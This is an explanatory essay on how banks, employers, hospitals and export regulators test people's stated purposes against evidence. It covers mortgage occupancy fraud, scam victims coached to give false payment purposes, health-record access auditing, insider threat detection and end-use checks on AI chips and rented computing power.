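No one knows how useful suspicious activity reports (SARs) are, partly because few agencies have counted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies usually do not track the reports' usefulness, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped. GAO has also found that agencies used FinCEN's own portal to look at about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Banks file cash reports automatically above a threshold, whether or not anyone is suspicious, so this figure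 does not measure how often agencies use SARs, though it is sometimes cited in arguments about them.

Without feedback, a bank has little reason to raise its standards for reporting. A needless SAR costs it only the paperwork, while a failure to report can be ruinous. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year. In the threshold for action, $c$ is small and $L$ is very large for the bank, so it reports on slight evidence.

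### Borrowers who said they would live in the house

Mortgages are better suited than anti-money-laundering figures to measuring how often a declared purpose is false. Applicants tell the lender whether they will live in the home or hold it as an investment, and within a year or so it is possible to see which they did. They have a reason to lie, since lenders charge owner-occupants less. Anti-money-laundering figures cannot provide this measure because nobody learns the truth about most accounts.

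In *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance*, Elul, Payne and Tilson (2023) identified borrowers who had misstated their purpose. They used a dataset that matches individual mortgage records, which contain the borrower's declaration, with credit bureau files, which contain information about where the borrower lived (Philadelphia Fed, *How Occupancy Fraud Contributed to Defaults When the Housing Bubble Burst*). A self-declared owner-occupant who never appears at the new address looks like an investor.

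By this measure, false owner-occupants made up one-third of what Elul and colleagues call the effective investor population, which includes both declared and undeclared investors. Their share of all borrowers would be much smaller, since most people who take out a mortgage do live in the house. The practice continued after the housing bubble of the 2000s, and it appeared in loans that banks kept, loans backed by government-sponsored enterprises, and loans that banks packaged and sold to private investors.

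The borrowers who misstated their purpose defaulted at a rate 75% higher than similar borrowers who declared themselves investors, according to a conference abstract by Elul and colleagues. An earlier version of the study (Elul and colleagues, 2019) found that they accounted for one-sixth of the loans in default by the end of 2008. Their defaults were also more likely to be "strategic", meaning the borrower could apparently have kept paying but chose to stop, typically because the house had become worth less than the debt.

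Borrowers who falsely claimed they would live in the house defaulted more often than both real owner-occupants and declared investors. Investors may walk away from a house more readily than people who live in it, but that wouldn't explain why these borrowers did worse than other investors. Their lower interest rate should, if anything, have made their loans easier to keep up. The most likely explanation is that riskier borrowers had more to gain from the lie, or that people willing to mislead a lender are also more willing to abandon a loan. In either case, the false purpose indicated a higher risk of default than investor status alone.

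The study infers the lie from later conduct, so some honest people will look like liars. A buyer may lose a job in the new city or separate from a partner before moving in. If the group includes such people, they have probably lowered its default rate, and the rate among deliberate liars would be higher than the study found. For a lender deciding about one borrower, though, an unchanged address is only a reason to ask what happened.

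This case offers about the best conditions for checking a declared purpose. The borrower declares one of two possible purposes, others record what the borrower does later, and researchers can examine many loans at once. Even so, the evidence arrives after the lender has paid out the money.

### When the victim gives the false purpose

In the cases so far, the person who misstates a purpose stands to gain from it, but in many payment scams the customer is the victim. A fraudster persuades them to send the money themselves. Identity checks don't catch this because the real customer is using the correct password and wants to make the payment.

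Banks in several countries ask what a payment is for before they send it. The customer picks an answer from a list, such as paying a bill, buying a car, investing, or moving money to another of their own accounts. The bank can then warn about scams involving that kind of payment and compare the answer with what it knows about the payee and the customer.

Fraudsters coach their victims to give a false purpose when the bank asks what a payment is for. A caller who claims to work for the bank's security team may say that the customer's savings are in danger and must go to a "safe account" at once. The caller adds that some of the bank's staff are in on the theft, so the customer should tell anyone who asks that the money is for building work. The customer does so, thinking it will protect them from criminals. The payment screen then shows advice on checking a builder's invoice instead of the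 warning about safe accounts, which describes what is happening.

Other victims answer truthfully as far as they know. Someone who has fallen for a fake investment scheme will choose "investing". An employee who pays a forged invoice from what seems to be a regular supplier will say it is for supplies, and the payment will fit the company's business. In these cases, a purpose check compares the payment with what the victim believes, and the fraudster has already made sure the two match.

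The bank can still find a mismatch by comparing the customer's answer with the transaction and the accounts involved. Building work is a poor explanation when a customer has just emptied three savings accounts to pay a private individual whose account is two weeks old. Asking whether anyone has told the customer what to say to the bank may also work better than asking about the payment's purpose, because the question describes the scam to the customer while it is happening. The fraudster can coach the customer to answer that question too, but information about the payee's account is harder to manipulate because it comes from another bank.

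Asking customers to confirm what they want is a weak safeguard. In 2018 fraudsters convinced Fiona Philipp, a Barclays customer, and her husband that they had to move their savings to protect the money. She instructed the bank to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates and confirmed that she wanted to make the payments. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays had no duty to refuse, because the instructions were clear and came from the customer herself. Since October 2024, separate rules have required British banks to reimburse most victims of such scams for payments within the country, up to £85,000, which gives banks a financial reason to question doubtful payments.

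One case cannot show how often questions and warnings work, and there is little public evidence on this. The number of payments customers abandon after a warning is not a reliable measure, because some of those payments were legitimate and some victims will have tried again with better instructions from the fraudster. A fair test would be to show the warning to a random half of customers making similar payments and compare how much each half later lost to fraud, including through other banks.

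FinCEN's recovery figures give some idea of how much victims lose when a bank's questions fail to stop a fraud. Its Rapid Response Program asks foreign authorities to freeze money stolen through online fraud. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN received reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze half of that, $182.2 million, and returned $95.5 million to victims, about 26% of the reported losses. Half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which an employee pays a forged invoice or obeys a forged instruction from a manager. Most of those employees could have sincerely told their bank what the payment was for.

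## How organisations compare employees' data access with their work

Employers seldom need to ask why an employee opened a file, because they assign the work and keep records of it, such as ward rotas, case files and repair tickets. A hospital can check its appointment book, for example, whereas a bank questioning a foreign transfer has to rely on the customer or outsiders to explain it.

Comparing employees' data access with their work is meant to catch misuse like that of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. In 2015 an acquaintance who was working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a woman's licence plate in a police database and find out whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with a valid password and had permission to use the database, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021),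 the US Supreme Court held that the search did not break the federal computer-crime law, which covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them but not people who use permitted access for a bad reason. Other laws may still apply, but much of the job of policing such misuse falls to employers.

In 2016 the Associated Press asked US state agencies and big-city police departments for their disciplinary records. It found more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which staff who had misused databases resigned or were fired or suspended. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, told the Senate of 12 cases of intentional misuse in about a decade. Both counts include only misuse that was detected. In one of the NSA cases, an employee searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on the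 first day of access, and later said it was for practice.

### Attaching permitted purposes to data

An organisation can check an employee's purpose before the employee sees any data. In 2002 Agrawal and colleagues proposed "Hippocratic databases", which store two extra tables alongside personal data. One lists the purposes for which the organisation may use each type of information, which outsiders may receive it and how long to keep it. The other lists the purposes each user may give for accessing data.

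Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, build on this idea. They arrange purposes in a tree, with general ones at the top and specific ones below. Each piece of data carries a set $A$ of allowed purposes and a set $P$ of prohibited ones, and each request carries an access purpose $a$. The system grants the request only if

$$a\in A^{\downarrow}\quad\text{and}\quad a\notin P^{\updownarrow}$$

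Here $A^{\downarrow}$ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree, while $P^{\updownarrow}$ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them.

Suppose a customer's record can be used for direct marketing but not for email marketing. A request to use it for telephone marketing succeeds, but a request to email a special offer fails because that purpose falls under email marketing in the tree. A request for "direct marketing" also fails, even though the label explicitly allows it, because direct marketing includes email, so the employee has to choose a narrower purpose.

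The employee states a purpose for the access, and the system checks only that the employee's role allows that purpose. Byun and colleagues tighten this check by adding conditions. In their example, only members of the email marketing team whose job is to send service updates can state that purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm.

A member of that team who wants a neighbour's address can still state "service updates" at 11 am and get it. In *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011) verify the access purpose from attributes of the user and the context, but an employee on the right team at the right hour has those attributes even when lying about the purpose. These systems establish that a purpose is permitted for this role and this data, but not that it is the real one. They are most useful against honest mistakes, such as when a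 salesperson does not know that a customer has opted out of email. They would have done little against Van Buren, whose role allowed searches for investigations, unless they had also required a case that involved the licence plate.

### Looking for a reason behind each access

Hospitals often cannot write strict rules in advance about which records each employee may open. Residents and medical students may change departments every week, and wrongly refusing access can harm a patient. Many hospitals therefore let staff open far more records than they need and log who opened what. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, proposed a way to search such a log for accesses that have no apparent reason.

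One method for auditing access to hospital records starts with a log entry, such as Dr Dave opening Alice's record. The software searches for a path that leads from Alice, through the hospital's other data, back to Dave. If Alice had an appointment with Dave, the path is short and explains the access. If her appointment was with Dr Mike, it explains Dave's access only if something else connects the two doctors, such as working in the same department. Each type of path is a template that can explain thousands of accesses. The software finds common templates automatically, and an administrator reviews them before use. The hospital can show the explanations to patients who ask who has read their records, and its compliance office can focus on accesses that no template explains.

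Fabbri and LeFevre tried this on a week of access logs from the University of Michigan Health System. The logs held about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The share of accesses they could explain depended heavily on whether they counted users' repeat accesses to the same record.

| Explanations in use | Accesses tested | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, visit or document linking the patient to that user, or a repeat access | All | 90% |
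| The same, without repeat accesses | First accesses only | 11% |
| The first set, plus inferred work groups | All, on the seventh day | Over 94% |
| Direct links only, with laboratory, medication and radiology records added | First accesses on the seventh day | 34% |
| Longer paths that also use work groups | First accesses on the seventh day | 73% |

The 11% is so low because an appointment usually names only the doctor. Nurses who work with that doctor open the record too, but the database did not show who worked with whom. Fabbri and LeFevre inferred this from the log by linking people who open the same records. The strength of the link between users $u$ and $v$ is

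$$w(u,v)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i^{2}}$$

where the sum runs over the patients whose records both users opened, and $n_i$ is the number of users who opened patient $i$'s record. A patient whom only these two users looked up adds 1/4 to the link, while a patient whom 20 people looked up adds 1/400. A clustering program then sorts strongly linked users into groups. One of the groups it found consisted of people from the cancer centre. Another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students who were training there that week.

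Broader groups explain more accesses, including ones that should remain unexplained. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. With their initial data, over 90% of the accesses that the group templates explained were real. When they added laboratory, medication and radiology records, the share that were real fell to 66% at the same level of grouping.

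Even this test is probably easier than catching real snoopers. They look up colleagues, relatives and neighbours rather than random patients, and a colleague is more likely than a random patient to share a work group with them. The groups also come from the access log, so someone who regularly browses a department's records without a reason may end up in that department's group. The researchers had no list of known snoopers, so the study does not measure how many the method would catch.

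It does show which staff would trigger false alarms. If 6% of accesses went unexplained all week, reviewers would have about 270,000 to check. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. These staff treat patients who have no appointment with them, and the data did not record why each nurse had treated a patient. A hospital could clear many of these alarms by recording requests for their help, which would be fairer than asking the same nurses to explain their accesses every week.

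### A nurse opens a colleague's record

Suppose a nurse on an orthopaedic ward opens the record of a physiotherapist at the same hospital. The physiotherapist's only recent appointment was at the skin clinic. The software finds no appointment with the nurse or document by the nurse in the record, and no work group that includes both the nurse and the skin clinic's staff, so it sends the access to a reviewer.

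The reviewer can check several innocent explanations without asking the nurse. The staff rota will show whether the nurse covered a shift at the clinic. If the nurse closed the record after four seconds and then opened that of a ward patient with a similar name, the nurse probably opened the first record by mistake. The nurse may also say that the physiotherapist asked for help finding a test result. Even if that is true, opening the record may still have broken the rules. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes a trial at a medical centre that forbids staff to open the records of coworkers, friends or relatives without prior written authorisation.

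If the physiotherapist had instead been on the nurse's own ward for a knee operation, the software would have treated the work group as the explanation for the access, and nobody would have reviewed it. No review would be needed if the nurse was caring for the physiotherapist, but misuse would be missed if the nurse was off duty and looked out of curiosity. Bed assignments could help distinguish care from curiosity, provided the hospital records them accurately.

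Some hospitals ask employees why they need a record before it opens. AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* explains that a system can require extra authentication and a specific business reason before opening a marked record. US health privacy law does not require hospitals to protect all their employees' records this way. Other hospitals rely on monitoring access afterwards. UC Davis Health's *Grace under pressure, part 2* (2025) tells staff about a case in which a monitoring tool flagged an employee who had opened a patient's record with no clear connection to work.

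Telling employees that their improper access was noticed can greatly reduce repeat violations. In a seven-month trial reported by Jiang and colleagues, a monitoring system identified 444 staff who had opened the records of patients they were not treating, without permission. About half received an email that night saying that they had opened a record "without a known work-related purpose". During the trial, 2% of them did so again, compared with 40% of those who received no email. The hospital later confirmed that all the accesses were violations, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how many legitimate accesses the system also flagged. One of the researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring.

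The trial also shows a weakness in treating repeat accesses as explained. Of the 326 further violations in the group without emails, 313 involved the same patient as the first. The Michigan templates would have counted these later accesses as explained because the snooper had already opened the record once. An auditor can avoid this by accepting a repeat access only if the first access had its own explanation.

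People sometimes open records for a purpose that is real but not allowed. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Case of Note*, an audit of one suspicious chart led to the discovery that a physician had opened nearly 4,000 charts of other doctors' patients, from a remote workstation outside working hours. The physician said that the purpose was education and that they had thought this was permitted. The hospital found no sign that the physician had disclosed the information inappropriately, and it required privacy training. In the Commissioner's *PHIPA Decision 264* (2024), a radiologist opened the records of a sister-in-law and members of her family, and the sister-in-law alerted the hospital.

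### Emergency overrides

When a patient is unconscious, a doctor may need a record that the normal rules block. Hospitals therefore provide an override, often called "breaking the glass". The user states a reason and gets access immediately, and someone is supposed to review the access later. A patient could die if a legitimate request is refused, so it makes sense to grant nearly every request.

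Reviewing overrides afterwards works only if they are uncommon. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, studied the logs of a hospital that used overrides extensively and found that they were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was not feasible. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a 2021 review, cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had authorised themselves to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records. Most of them were presumably doing their jobs under access rules too narrow for the work, and when overrides are routine, using one is very weak evidence of misuse.

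Overrides are much rarer in My Health Record, Australia's national system of health summaries. Patients can restrict access with a code, which a clinic or pharmacy can override if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office found in 2019 that providers had used the override 205 times that March, in about 0.1% of all accesses. Only 8.2% of those uses, or about 17, involved a record the patient had restricted, so in the rest there was nothing to override. This looks more like confusion than snooping, since a snooper would gain nothing from the override, and using it automatically notifies the agency that runs the system.

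The agency asked for a written explanation each time. Some providers never replied, and some replies indicated a possible breach of the law, but the agency had not referred any of these cases to the privacy commissioner.

In 2022, providers used the emergency access override in Australia's My Health Record system 6,557 times. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used the override that year, and 272 replied. According to its 2024 report, *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, 65% of those who answered the question said they had not used it. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs.

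Over 63% gave no reason that matched the emergencies for which the override exists, but only 5% gave no lawful reason. Many of the others in the 63% said that the patient had consented, which can make the access lawful but does not call for an override. The 5% is an unreliable measure of abuse because it comes largely from organisations that did not know what their staff had done. The OAIC also sent guidance warning providers not to use the function when a patient forgets the code, or to check a job applicant's vaccination status. Someone with access to the clinic's appointments could check many of these reasons in a minute or two, which is manageable for the few thousand overrides made nationwide each year.

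### Government insider threat programmes

Intelligence agencies also worry about staff who take information from networks they are authorised to use. After Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of classified and sensitive documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama issued Executive Order 13587 in October 2011. It requires federal agencies that use classified networks to run insider threat programmes. Under minimum standards issued in November 2012, each agency must put a senior official in charge, train its staff to recognise and report warning signs, and monitor what users do on classified networks. It must also have a team that can combine information from security, counterintelligence, personnel and computer records.

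Organisations combine these records because any one signal is weak evidence of misuse. An analyst on the Africa desk who opens a report about submarines might be curious or helping a colleague. The same access looks more suspicious if the analyst has also copied files to a removable drive, failed to report a trip abroad and given notice. But such signals are not always independent. A divorce can lead to debts, odd working hours and a complaint from a manager within the same month.

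Jack Teixeira's case shows that gathering signals is of limited use if nobody passes them on. Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He needed access to a classified network for his job, but he did not need to study the intelligence reports on it. In September 2022 a supervisor saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him viewing intelligence unrelated to his job. He was posting classified material on Discord, an online chat service, and continued until shortly before his arrest in April.

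That December, the Air Force's inspector general reported that some members of the unit had known of up to four suspicious incidents and had not fully reported them to security officials. They had noticed the mismatch without any software, and a full report would probably have led to restrictions on Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by months. The inspector general also criticised the unit for inviting its technicians to weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission. The briefings gave technicians an innocent explanation for their interest in intelligence and made it less clear what Teixeira's job required.

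### Testing detection software on invented employees

Agencies and companies rarely publish logs that contain real spies or thieves, so researchers often test detectors on synthetic data. The best-known dataset comes from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It simulates logins, emails, web browsing, file copying and removable drive use at an invented company. In one scenario, an employee who has never worked late or used a removable drive starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company. In another, an employee visits job websites and then copies far more files than before.

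Detectors can find the malicious employees from changes in their habits, which is closer to anomaly detection than to a purpose check. The data give job titles and departments but not the detailed assignments that would show whether an employee needed a particular file for a particular task. In a widely used version, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious. Few real companies can have so many, so precision measured on this version will be misleadingly high. A later version has 5 among 4,000, which is more realistic but leaves very few cases for judging a detector.

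Most studies with language models have the same problem. *Audit-LLM* (Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the job among several AI agents. One breaks the investigation into smaller questions, another builds tools for searching the logs, and others use the tools to reach a verdict and debate it when they disagree. Such a system could in principle read a repair ticket and judge whether it explains a file access, which older statistical detectors cannot easily do. But the tests of Audit-LLM used two versions of the CERT data and another simulated network, so they show how well it finds scripted insiders and are weak evidence of how well it would work in real offices. Public descriptions of the CERT scenarios may also have been in the model's training data.

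Researchers also rarely test detectors for health records on real audit logs, according to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (May 2026). The paper adds that few have examined practical matters such as setting a baseline for each role or adjusting thresholds to reduce false alarms. Studies that do use real logs have other gaps. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes work by Menon and colleagues (2014), who predicted which patients a user would look up from the behaviour of similar users, much as a shop recommends products. They used past data from a single site and left out the time of day and the user's affiliation. Without those two facts, such a system could treat a night nurse's access as suspicious when she was covering another ward.

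## How exporters test a buyer's stated end use

Before shipping goods to a stranger abroad, an exporter has to judge what the buyer will do with them, which export rules call the *end use*. The exporter usually learns the end use from the buyer, and may never see the goods again after shipping them. An employer, by contrast, can compare a file access with work it assigned.

Under US law, the end use can decide whether a sale needs a licence. The government keeps a list of sensitive items, which need a licence for some destinations because of what they are. *Catch-all controls* extend the requirement to other items, even an ordinary pump, if the exporter knows that the item will go into, for example, a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme.

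Under US export regulations, a person "knows" something if they are certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true, though the regulations give no figure for "high". Officials can infer that awareness if the person consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

### From the buyer's statement to the sale

Suppose a furniture maker abroad orders a milling machine designed to cut complicated shapes out of hard metal. The seller asks for an end-use statement, a signed document saying who will use the machine, where, and for what purpose. The furniture maker writes that the machine is for making chairs. *Know Your Customer Resources*, a BIS presentation by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, recommends that exporters request an end-use statement when a customer may resell the goods, and that they keep copies of all documents and messages.

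Under BIS's guidance, an exporter who sees no red flags can normally rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to check it. But a machine for cutting hard metal is a strange choice for making wooden chairs, so this seller has a duty to inquire.

The buyer replies that it has started making plastic chairs and wants to cut its own steel moulds. This is a good answer, but a smuggler who knew the trade could also give it. The seller could ask to see a drawing of a mould and the contract for the moulding press, and could send its own engineer to install the machine. The engineer would see where the machine is and what stands next to it, which is one reason to worry about a buyer who declines the visit.

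A seller who ships despite remaining doubts may have the "knowledge" that makes the sale a violation. The safe course is to drop the order or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. Applying for a licence may delay an honest buyer's order. Applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*.

Because the duty to inquire depends on what the seller has noticed, a seller might choose to notice less. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and forbids it. For example, a company may not instruct its sales staff to tell customers to keep quiet about the end use, and such a policy would usually count against the company in an enforcement case. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's. If a sales agent hears at a trade fair that the furniture maker's owner also makes missile parts, the company can be liable even if the agent never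 tells the compliance office.

The rule against self-blinding covers only the information that reaches a company in the normal course of business. A company with a short order form will see fewer red flags than one with a long form, and so will have fewer inquiries to make, without breaking the rule.

### What the red flags compare

BIS's list has grown to 29 red flags, and only some of them involve a mismatch between a purpose and a product.

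| What the seller compares | Example from BIS's list | Is it a purpose mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Product with line of business | A factory that makes older types of chip orders equipment for advanced ones | Yes |
| Product with the country's technical level | Chip-making equipment is going to a country with no electronics industry | Yes, if the buyer says it will stay there |
| Buyer's knowledge with the product | The buyer does not know how the product performs but still wants it | Partly |
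| Service terms with normal use | The buyer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance | Partly |
| Seller's questions with the buyer's answers | The buyer is unclear about whether the product will be re-exported | No, this is evasiveness |
| Delivery with normal trade | Delivery dates are vague | No, this is an anomaly or evasiveness |
| Buyer with restricted parties | The buyer's managers overlap with those of a restricted company | No, this concerns identity |

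Comparing the product with the buyer's line of business is the most direct test, because the seller can ask what this buyer would do with this product. A comparison with the country's technical level is cruder, because it would flag the first company to open a chip factory in any country, even if its plans were genuine.

A buyer's ignorance of the product is a warning sign only if the person placing the order should know about it. The engineer who will run a machine should be able to discuss its precision, but a purchasing clerk may know little more than the part number. Refusing installation can also be innocent, since a large manufacturer may have its own technicians.

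Evasiveness differs from a mismatch because it leaves the seller without a clear purpose to compare with the order. It can still be a good reason to stop a sale, but the seller is then reacting to the lack of an answer, and an answer might have explained the order.

Some shipping details cast doubt on a buyer's stated purpose. For example, an order may list a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, as the product's final destination. A freight forwarder has no use for a milling machine, so someone else must be the real user. BIS applies the same reasoning when a distributor without a factory orders chip-making equipment that suppliers normally customise for the user.

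One red flag on the list is a new customer requesting an item that the seller designed or modified for an earlier customer that is now on the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties that face special export restrictions. This flag probably has a high likelihood ratio, because few honest new customers would need an item made to another company's design, while a company that had taken over the restricted customer's work would need it.

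### Explosives precursors in the European Union

The European Union's rules on explosives precursors, dual-use chemicals that can go into homemade explosives, address the buyer's stated use more explicitly. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, restricts the sale of some of these chemicals above set concentrations. Members of the public can buy the restricted products only where a member state has a licensing scheme. Businesses can buy them, but the seller must ask for the buyer's trade and intended use and assess whether the two are consistent. The seller can skip this if it checked the same customer within the past year and the new order does not differ significantly.

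A European seller must ask every new business customer for a restricted product to state a purpose, whereas an American exporter may have no duty to ask until a red flag appears. An American exporter who has doubts can turn down the order and do nothing more. A European seller may also refuse a suspicious transaction, but it must report the transaction to the authorities within 24 hours of judging it suspicious, even if no sale took place.

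The regulation lists five kinds of customer behaviour that sellers should consider along with all the other circumstances. Two are seeming unclear about the intended use, and seeming unfamiliar with it or being unable to explain it plausibly. The others are ordering a quantity, combination or concentration that is uncommon for legitimate use, being unwilling to provide proof of identity or similar details, and insisting on unusual methods of payment.

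An unusual order is the only sign that involves comparing the purchase itself with legitimate use. Judging how well a customer explains a purpose is riskier, because someone who is nervous, new to a trade or speaking a second language may explain an honest purpose badly, while a liar can rehearse. Checking whether an order fits the customer's trade would not flag one like Breivik's for farm fertiliser.

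Where private buyers can apply for a licence, the authority must also consider whether a lower concentration or another substance would serve the same purpose. A truthful applicant can still fail this test. The test may also be easier to apply than a test of honesty, since the authority can judge whether a substitute would work without judging the applicant's character.

### What officials find when they visit buyers

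Once the goods have left, a seller has few ways to learn whether the buyer told the truth, so US officials visit some buyers. They can check before shipment that the buyer is genuine, or afterwards that the goods are present and the buyer is using them as intended. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Only 54 took place before shipment, so nearly all could detect a diversion but not prevent it.

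An officer's visit can end in one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the user is complying with the licence and the rules. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the officer could not find the company or the company refused to cooperate.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives ratings for 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly related to Russia or Belarus. Officers rated 544 favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). An unverified result can be worrying, though it does not prove a lie. In one case, the company did not respond and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods' recipient was supposed to be.

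These percentages do not show how often buyers in general lie, because BIS checks shipments it considers risky. They may not describe risky buyers accurately either. BIS has a guide for choosing shipments, but the auditors found that most of the specialists they interviewed did not know about it or did not use it. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months, and another went back up to five years. Different specialists could therefore have produced different percentages from the same set of exports.

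Few shipments get a visit. For exports to China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks on about 1.8 million exports in the 2024 fiscal year, about 1 in 10,000. Many of those exports were presumably harmless, so the share of sensitive exports checked would be higher. Of the 642 checks BIS approved over five years, 23 never took place, and BIS's managers learned this only from the audit.

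A check is also of little use if nobody acts on the result. In the Russia and Belarus audit, specialists had opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks. They had also left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off the watch list that BIS uses to flag licence applicants for extra scrutiny, so those 15 could have ordered again without facing that scrutiny.

The State Department runs a separate programme for military goods, called Blue Lantern. It closed more than 350 cases in the 2025 fiscal year and found 27% unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a trade law firm's summary of the department's report. The firm's summary for the year before, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, gives 123 unfavourable cases out of 341, or 36%. The leading reasons were:

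| Reason for an unfavourable finding | 2024 cases | 2025 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information about a foreign party, or an unreliable one | 27 | 29 |
| Unable to confirm the order or receipt of the goods | 10 | 20 |
| Unable to confirm that the foreign party exists | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| Party not covered by the licence | 22 | Not among the leading reasons |
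| Unauthorised re-export or transfer | 4 | Not among the leading reasons |

The 2025 reasons add up to 118, but 27% of about 350 cases is only about 95, so officials probably gave more than one reason for some cases.

Few of these reasons show that a buyer lied about the end use. A company with a poor lock on its storeroom may still be using the goods as it promised. The strongest evidence of a false end use is an unauthorised re-export or transfer, which accounted for only 4 cases in 2024. But a buyer who has sold the goods to someone else has a good reason to refuse a visit, so some of the buyers who refused may have diverted the goods.

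Blue Lantern's 27% looks much worse than BIS's 6% partly because the agencies also classify results differently. If a buyer refuses to cooperate, BIS rates the check "unverified", while the State Department counts it as unfavourable. Adding BIS's unverified results to its unfavourable ones raises its figure to about 20%.

Blue Lantern cases are not a random sample either. The State Department stressed in its earlier reports that it selects the transactions most at risk of diversion or misuse, as Jensen noted on the legal website JD Supra. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 buyers give a false end use, and that officials check 400 buyers, including 100 of those 1,000. If the checks were perfectly accurate, 25% would be unfavourable, even though only 1% of all buyers had lied. If officials chose less well the next year and their 400 checks included only 50 of the liars, the share would fall to 12.5%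 without any buyer becoming more honest. The drop from 36% to 27% could therefore reflect better compliance, different targets or both.

### Advanced AI chips and rented computing power

Advanced chips used to train and run AI models are the most prominent current problem in checking end use. The United States restricts their sale to China, so a Chinese buyer may try to get them through a company in another country. In May 2025 BIS published guidance on preventing such diversion. One of its warning signs is a data centre operator that cannot show it has the power, cooling or space to run the equipment it is ordering.

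A buyer will find it hard to explain away an order for more chips than the stated site can power. An Nvidia H200 chip can draw 700 watts, according to the company's published specifications, so 5,000 of them would need 3.5 megawatts before counting the cooling and the rest of the servers. A building with a 1-megawatt connection could not run them. The seller can ask the electricity company to confirm the size of the connection, or send an engineer to check it.

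Adequate power shows that a site could use the chips, but they may still be sent elsewhere. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. One of them was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, which made the servers. If the charges are true, a senior person at the seller already knew where the servers were going. Checking for red flags is little use when the people selling the goods are part of the scheme.

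A Chinese company may not need to import the chips, since it can rent time on them over the internet from a data centre in another country. BIS issued a rule in November 2026 to stop companies using such arrangements to get around its restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows, at the time of the sale, that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule treats companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries the same way.

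The rule took effect on November 19. It sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The threshold applies to the combined total at a data centre, or across several that operate as one. An operator that rented 400 H200s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would exceed it, even though neither customer would alone. The customers might not know about each other, so the exporter could learn the total only from the operator.

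The stated purpose of a buyer that resells computing power is hard to check. "Renting out servers" is consistent with an order for almost any number of chips and with almost any customer. The buyer may also be unable to name all its customers, because some will sign up after the chips arrive.

BIS avoids part of this difficulty by making the licence depend on where the operator's customers have their headquarters, not on what they compute. This is closer to an identity check than a purpose check and is easier to apply, but it treats a Chinese company designing video games the same way as one designing missiles. It can also miss a customer that hides its Chinese parent behind companies registered elsewhere.

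An exporter can still ask the operator how much capacity it has already promised and to whom, who the ultimate parent company of each large customer is, and, if a bank is financing the data centre because of one big rental contract, who signed that contract. Company registers can confirm some of the ownership answers, and an independent auditor could check the rental records without showing the exporter every customer's name. Those records would show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not necessarily what for.

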